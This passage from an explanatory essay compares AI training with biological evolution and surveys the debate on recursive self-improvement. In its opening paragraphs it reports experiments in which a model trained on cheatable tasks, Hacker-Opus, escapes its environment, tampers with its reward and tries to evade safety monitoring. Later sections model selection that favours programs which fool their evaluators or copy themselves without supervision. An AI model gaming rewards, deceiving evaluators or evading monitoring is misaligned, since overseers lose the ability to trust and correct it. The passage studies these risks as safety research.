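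Two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward served as a check on the method. The gap on the Python test for gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after it. Kimi K2.5 had developed a weaker tendency to cheat, and its gap changed far less. This is good evidence that the measure detects a real difference between models. However, the o3 versions had no safety training, so their results do not measure the behaviour of the model that OpenAI released.

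A second experiment tested the effect of faulty rewards. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a team at Anthropic that included Hubinger trained a model the size of the company's Opus models on 80 sets of tasks known to allow cheating. The tasks came from Anthropic's real training environments. The team wanted to find out what a normal training run might produce if a company did little to prevent cheating.

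The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat, and its misbehaviour spread well beyond the tasks it had trained on. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its permitted environment and attacked other systems to get an answer key, even after describing one of the targets as real. It was willing to tamper with its own reward, gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader and tried to get around safety monitoring. The model before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

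Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved when no grader was apparent and misbehaviour would not have earned a high score. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or plan for rewards beyond the current task. They tentatively conclude that cheating in training may have contributed to real security incidents involving AI agents in 2026. Comparing Hacker-Opus with its starting version gives strong evidence that the training changed it, but weaker evidence about what caused the incidents, because those involved other models, trained differently.

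The results differ from what the ice cream example would suggest. People acquired drives that only loosely follow genetic fitness, but Hacker-Opus seems to have acquired a desire for something very close to the score itself, as if people had come to want genetic fitness. Carlsmith's argument can explain this, because a model that learns about honesty from human writing also learns about tests, scores and graders, and training can give it goals based on those concepts too. In the terms of Hubinger and colleagues, much of the failure was in outer alignment, since the training rewarded cheating.

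Researchers can use experiments to answer questions that the comparison with evolution leaves open. They can compare the same model before and after training, change one part of the training at a time, and test whether a remedy works, whereas human evolution happened only once and had no control group. But experiments on current models do not establish how a much more capable model would behave. Soares wrote in advance that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, because he expects the failure only after a system's abilities become general. He acknowledged that sceptics might therefore see no convincing evidence until it was too late.

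### What each comparison would have a designer do

A designer who accepts Hubinger and colleagues' argument would vary the training so that fewer goals fit the rewards, for example by painting the doors different colours. Since no set of training mazes can distinguish between every pair of goals, the designer would also want ways to examine the goal inside the network. Yudkowsky and Soares think these precautions would fail with a superhuman AI, and call for an international ban on building one.

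If training resembles childhood, as Byrnes holds, the designer's main job is to choose the system's basic drives. The designer would have to work out, as Ev failed to do, what each drive would lead to once the system can change its surroundings. Sutton's approach would make this choice even more important, because an agent that learns only from its own experience starts without guidance from human writing.

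Karpathy's comparison emphasizes the text a model imitates. Pope likewise expects a model's values to depend far more on its data than on the design of its network, and he thinks AI systems that repeatedly rewrite their own training data are riskier than those that improve the training software. To test whether safety methods will survive technical progress, he proposes that developers combine any of eight methods he lists with any of eleven recent advances and measure whether the method still works. Developers can start these tests without deciding whether evolution is a good model for AI training.

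Qi and colleagues' experiment led them to recommend that companies search their training tasks for ways models could cheat and monitor what models do during training. Højmark and colleagues concluded from theirs that saved versions of a model should be tested for reward-seeking before training ends, because a model that does whatever it predicts its graders will reward may do well on the final safety tests.

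## AI systems that redesign AI systems: faster than selection, or subject to it?

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good forecast that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in Yudkowsky 2013, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*). AI researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems, including itself, and the improved systems continue the work.

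Lo and Zhao recount a 1991 essay in which the physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin argued that control over the evolution of artificial organisms could shift from people to the organisms themselves. Evolution would then run far faster, because the organisms could pass on what they had learned and design changes instead of waiting for random ones. Copies that change quickly may still compete for computing power, though, so systems that design their successors do not necessarily escape selection.

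### Why Yudkowsky expects an explosion

Natural selection improves animals but hardly ever improves its own method. After the forager's memory variant has spread, evolution still works by mutation, recombination and reproduction, and the next useful mutation comes no sooner and spreads no faster. Yudkowsky made this point central to his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He allowed a few exceptions, such as the invention of cells and of sex, which he thought were so important that biologists divide the history of life by them. In MacKay's model, sex alone makes selection far faster.

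Yudkowsky saw the same pattern in human history. People invented writing and science, which changed how they think, but they did not redesign their brains. In a passage quoted in Hanson's *Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism*, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI able to redesign itself "right down to the level of machine code" would break this pattern. Each improvement would make the AI better at improving itself, so progress over time would look nothing like the history of life so far.

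He later compared the question to a nuclear reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms, and k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows by itself if k is above 1. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k was only 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. A small share of the neutrons came after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting these delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI's rate of self-improvement would likewise depend on how much further improvement each improvement leads to and how long each round takes.

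Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue that the returns are high. Selection worked in much the same way over the last few million years, so progress should have slowed if each gain in intelligence had been much harder to find than the one before. Instead, hominin brains grew at a steady or rising rate. He added that if progress had slowed, other species should nearly have caught up, as has happened with poison, which many species have without any being far enough ahead to dominate the rest. He concluded that if a steady, unintelligent process could keep improving the brain, a process that became more intelligent as it went should accelerate.

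Yudkowsky considered whether selection on brains became stronger because hominins increasingly competed by outwitting one another. Brains could then have grown steadily even if returns were falling. He argued that returns could not have fallen far, since mutations with tiny advantages nearly always disappear by chance.

That reply sets a minimum for the extra offspring a mutation must bring, not for the gain in intelligence. Once people had language and tools to learn, a slightly better memory may have led to more extra children than it did before. Each step in intelligence could then have been smaller and still brought the same reproductive advantage. Yudkowsky accepts a version of this point for sexual selection, in which a small lead in cleverness may bring a large advantage in finding mates. The argument from rival species is also weak, because Neanderthals had brains as large as ours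 and were close competitors until they died out. Even a perfect record of how intelligence rose to the human level would not establish how hard the next steps are.

### Hanson's answer from culture and trade

Hanson called Yudkowsky's view "meta-level determinism" because it makes growth depend mainly on changes to the process that produces improvements. He thought it could be tested against history. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years after industry began. Growth became almost 280 times faster with farming, then another 60 times faster with industry, although neither change required a new kind of brain. The prehistoric figure is very rough, but the other two support Hanson's point that changing what people share can matter as much as changing how well one person thinks.

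Hanson credited culture with much of human success, as Pope later did, so he did not expect an AI to repeat the human leap. He also argued that a modern company buys nearly all its tools, parts and services from specialists, and that a group that tried to make everything itself would fall behind. He therefore doubted that one AI, improving itself in isolation, could outpace a world economy of people and other AI systems that trade with one another.

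Hanson's main historical example is the engineer Douglas Engelbart's computing team. In posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to use its tools to make better tools, keep the improvements secret, and come out only when it can dominate most industries. He thought Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But its tools did not make it extraordinarily productive, even at improving the tools, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson concluded that a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

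Yudkowsky answered that part of Engelbart's loop never improved, because better software helped the programmers but did not change their brains. The loop does differ from Good's machine in this way, and so does the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose language model never changes.

Hanson also argued that information leaks between competitors. The first form of life eliminated every trace of its rivals, but farming and industry spread much more evenly because others could copy what worked. Recent evolutionary coding systems fit his view, since Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve followed AlphaEvolve within about four months.

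Both writers expected fast change. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson expected AI to shorten the economy's doubling time to between a month and a year. Much of their disagreement was about whether the growth would happen inside one project or across the whole economy. This matters for safety because no competitor can restrain a project that is far ahead.

### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the growth would happen at all. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that a claim as extraordinary as an intelligence explosion needs strong evidence, and that the evidence is against it because good ideas become harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the number of components on a computer chip about every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the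 early 1970s.

Those figures also show what an explosion would require. An 18-fold increase over about 21 doublings means each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and a system twice as capable does twice as much of it per month. The next doubling then needs 1.14 times the work from researchers who work twice as fast, so it takes 57% as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If doubling a system's capability speeds up research by only 10%, the next doubling takes about 4% longer than the last, and progress slows. Diminishing returns therefore don't rule out an explosion. It depends on whether the researchers improve faster than research becomes harder, and nobody has a good estimate of that for AI.

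Thorstad adds that huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest improvements in performance. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, computing power had to grow exponentially to produce linear gains. The strength of this point depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Intelligence has no natural scale that settles which description is right, and the answer would not matter much to someone competing with the machine.

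His objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If an experiment has to run for a month or a factory takes three years to build, a faster thinker still has to wait. Yudkowsky expects an AI to avoid such delays at first by improving its software and renting computers. That works only while software alone can bring large gains.

### Selection, inherited learning and search compared

None of these writers had equations for how much faster self-directed evolution would be, but Lo and Zhao of MIT proposed some in November 2026. Their model can describe a population of foragers who must choose each season between gathering fruit and digging for roots. Only one of the two succeeds in any season, and only the foragers who chose it have children. If fruit succeeds in 80% of seasons, the lineage that does best in the long run sends 80% of its members to gather fruit and 20% to dig. A lineage that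 sent everyone to gather fruit would die out in the first season when fruit failed.

Let p be the probability that fruit succeeds and f the share of a lineage that gathers it. The lineage's error is the growth it loses by having the wrong f:

error = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

The error is zero when f equals p. Near that point it rises with the square of the gap between them, so halving the gap cuts the error to about a quarter.

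Now suppose that p changes permanently from 0.5 to 0.8. A few foragers already behave in the way that is now best, while the rest still split evenly. Lo and Zhao compare three ways for the population to adapt.

Under selection alone, no lineage changes its behaviour, and the population improves only because the better lineage outgrows the other. The better lineage's advantage in growth per generation, Δ, equals the other lineage's error, which here is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or 0.193. In the long run, the worse lineage's share of the population shrinks at the rate Δ, and the population's error shrinks at the rate 2Δ because it is approximately proportional to the square of that share.

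With inherited learning, the badly adapted lineage also learns, and its children start from what their parents learned. Each generation closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap and passes that gain on. If λ is 0.3, the share gathering fruit goes from 0.5 to 0.59 in one generation and to 0.653 in the next. The error shrinks at the rate −2 ln(1 − λ).

In what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, the lineage also tries n variants of its behaviour in each generation. Each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to a share ρ. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as before. Selecting among variants adds 2G to the rate, where G is the average of −ln(1 − ρU) and U is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. On the easiest problem, ρ is 1, so a single variant might close almost the whole gap, and G is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or 2.08 for four variants.

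| Way of adapting | Long-run rate | With λ = 0.3, n = 4 and ρ = 1 | Typical share of error left after one generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 2Δ | 0.39 | 68% |
| With inherited learning | −2 ln(1 − λ) | 0.71 | 49% |
| With learning and search | −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2G | 4.9 | 0.8% |

At these rates, reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 12 generations under selection, six or seven with learning and one with search. Selection also needs time to make the better lineage common, which adds roughly 48 generations if that lineage starts as one forager in 10,000. If no forager starts with the new behaviour, selection can't produce it, because the model has no mutation. Learning and search don't need any forager to start with the right behaviour.

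Learning can be slower than selection. With λ at 0.1, its rate is only 0.21, about half that of selection alone. Selection still operates when foragers learn, but as the badly adapted lineage improves, the other lineage loses its advantage and stops replacing it. This leaves a large group of slow learners who are good enough to survive. In this example, learning is faster in the long run only if λ is above about 0.175. Lo and Zhao's simulations of a smaller change, from 0.4 to 0.6, show the same reversal. Selection alone took about 145 generations to remove 99% of the error, compared with 22 for learning with λ at 0.1 and 223 for learning with λ at 0.01.

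The advantage of search depends heavily on the problem. If one variant can close at most half the gap, four variants give a total rate of about 1.75 instead of 4.9, and even an unlimited number would not raise it above 2.1. When making variants uses resources, the policy that uses the least overall is to make fewer of them on harder problems. With λ at 0.1 and each variant using a twentieth of the resources of a round of learning, the best number is nine if ρ is 1, three if it is 0.2 and none if it is 0.005.

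The model overstates how well search usually works, because it assumes that every variant moves towards the right answer and only the distance is random. Finding the right direction is often most of the problem, as it is for random changes to a neural network. A language model that understands a program comes closer to Lo and Zhao's assumption, but it can still propose changes that break the program.

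The model also omits the feedback that Good and Yudkowsky cared about most. Its agents adapt quickly but never become better at adapting, because λ, n and ρ stay the same in every generation. Lo and Zhao leave that feedback for later work.

### Fast progress towards the wrong target

The discussion so far has assumed that the evaluator has the right target. Lo and Zhao also prove a theorem about an evaluator with the wrong one. The agent approaches the wrong target exactly as fast as it would have approached the right one, and the evaluator's measure shows no problem. But the agent's true error stops falling at a positive value, which more variants cannot reduce.

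Suppose the best share of fruit gatherers is 0.8 but the evaluator scores 0.7 highest. With the rates above, the agent gets very close to 0.7 within a generation or two. Its true error then stays at about 0.026, or 13% of its initial value.

Selection can still correct the population, since it depends on how many children people have and not on the evaluator's judgment. But the correctly adapted lineage now has an advantage of only 0.026 per generation. If it starts as one in 10,000, it takes about 360 generations to become common, and reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 90 more. A small mistake in the target is less harmful than a large one but much slower to correct. The correction also requires some of the population to have ignored the evaluator. If a company trained all its systems against the same faulty test, no such lineage would exist.

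### Selection among designs that never recur

Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, asks how selection would affect AI systems that design their own descendants. Evolutionary mathematics usually assumes small, reversible mutations, so a population moves back and forth across a landscape. But an AI might design a successor almost nothing like itself. Harris therefore replaces the landscape with a tree that branches forever. Each point on the tree is a program, each branch leads to a successor it might design, and the population never returns to an earlier point.

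In this model, people choose which programs get to run, but they do not choose the branches. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people give to its descendants. They might base that amount on how well the program does its job or on their impression of it.

If every program designs a single successor that is slightly less fit than itself, the fitness of the whole population falls, because there are no better programs to select. Even when there are several branches, the line of a fitter program can be overtaken. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but designs successors whose fitness is 1, while B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation A's line has 3 programs to B's 2, but after three generations it still has 3 while B's has grown to 8. Long-run success depends on the average growth of a program's whole line of descent, which Harris calls its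 lineage exponent. Selection can therefore favour a program that is good at designing successors over one that is better at its job.

Harris finds a condition that guarantees progress. Every program must have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and makes only further copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness approaches the highest value that any line of descent can reach. The chance can be small, because growth compounds. If locked copies of the best design so far make up 1% of a population and have a fitness of 2, while the rest have a fitness of 1.5, the locked copies become the majority in about 16 generations. Locked copies keep the population from losing a good design when its successors are worse, much as an archive does in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

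The guarantee has a drawback, because in the long run locked copies, which design nothing new, take over almost the whole population. It also concerns fitness, which may not match what people need. Harris points out that a high average would be little comfort if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe.

His last result concerns programs that gain fitness both from real ability and from fooling the people who judge them. If the two gains add up and programs inherit the two traits independently, then under the same conditions as before, selection pushes both traits to their maximum, even if no program intends to deceive anyone. Suppose ability can add at most 10 to fitness and deception at most 2. The deceptive line then grows by a factor of 12 per generation, while an equally able but honest line grows by a factor of 10. After ten generations, the deceptive line is about six times as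 large.

Harris suggests basing fitness on objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. Programs could still exploit flaws in the tests, but selection would not specifically favour fooling people. However, Hacker-Opus's cheating spread from training tasks to safety monitoring, which is a reason to doubt that exploiting tests and fooling people stay separate. The independence assumption in Harris's model also matters. Selection could favour honesty if honest and deceptive programs differ in ability, or if inspectors catch and remove deceptive programs.

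The programs in Harris's model do not communicate, form alliances, combine their code or react to what people do. Harris presents the model as a first attempt, and its conclusions are most useful as a list of things that could go wrong even in a very simple case.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Harris assumes that people keep control of the computers. In *PNAS*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels have warned about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can themselves evolve. Under what they call breeder conditions, people decide which systems reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. Under ecosystem conditions, systems spread according to how well they get copied and find resources, as wild animals and viruses do.

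The philosopher Maarten Boudry answered that AI is domesticated. He had defended this view at greater length with Simon Friederich in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), a reply to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks had argued that companies and armies will compete by giving AI systems more autonomy, and that this competition will favour selfish and deceptive systems. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems vary, get copied and compete, but argue that the outcome depends on what selects them. Wolves that had to survive by themselves stayed aggressive, while people bred dogs to be friendly. Customers and companies want obedient AI, so even ruthless competition between companies may favour docile systems.

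Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision. Their disagreement with those who warn about evolution is therefore partly about which conditions hold now and how long they will last.

Breeding also has a weakness, because it protects people only as far as they can see the traits they care about. Some barnyard grass in rice fields looks very like young rice because farmers spent centuries pulling up the plants that looked different. They controlled which plants survived, yet they unintentionally bred a weed that was hard to spot. This illustrates Harris's point about deception in a real population, since selection by people favours whatever escapes their notice.

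People who expect AI to stay domesticated would concentrate on choosing the right traits and noticing when a system starts to escape control, while those who fear that AI systems will form an ecosystem would try to prevent it by making sure that no system can copy itself, rent computers or change its successors without permission. Hendrycks proposes designing the motives of AI agents carefully, limiting what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation. Lo and Zhao want developers to have improvements tested independently before keeping them, and to be able to reject a change or halt the process. They would also slow or suspend self-improvement if systems change faster than people can check them.

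These proposals are compatible, and most of them slow down development. A company that tests every change independently will improve its systems more slowly than one that trusts its own scores. Competition between companies could therefore weaken the breeders' control even if every company would prefer to keep it.

### Is AI-led research speeding up?

These arguments are hard to settle partly because AI systems' effect on AI research is hard to measure. Anthropic uses an index to measure how much of its AI research its own models lead, but it has found no sustained doubling of the pace of that research.

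The speed of research does not necessarily rise in proportion to the share of the work that AI systems do. Suppose they take over a quarter of a project and finish their part instantly, while people do the rest at the old rate. The project then takes three-quarters as long, so research is only a third faster. If the AI systems took over half the work, the pace would double, and at 90% it would be ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration therefore comes near the end, when few tasks still depend on a person or an experiment. Both Thorstad and Yudkowsky would expect a modest effect so far, so seeing one doesn't show which of them is right.

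Researchers' impressions of how much AI speeds up their work are a poor substitute for measurement. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. It randomly assigned 246 tasks to be done with or without AI tools. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025 and have improved greatly since, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about current tools. But the trial still shows that people can misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

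Even a real gain in speed may not compound. If AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time brings the next discovery forward by only 1%, that is worth far less than a second discovery of the same size. In Yudkowsky's terms, k for this loop would be well below 1. An intelligence explosion requires each generation of systems to be better than the last at producing the next. Researchers could test for this by giving successive models the same research task and computing budget, then measuring how much each improves a standard starting system. If the gains grew from one model to the next, and grew faster than the problems became harder, the results would provide evidence that has been missing since Good made his argument in 1965.
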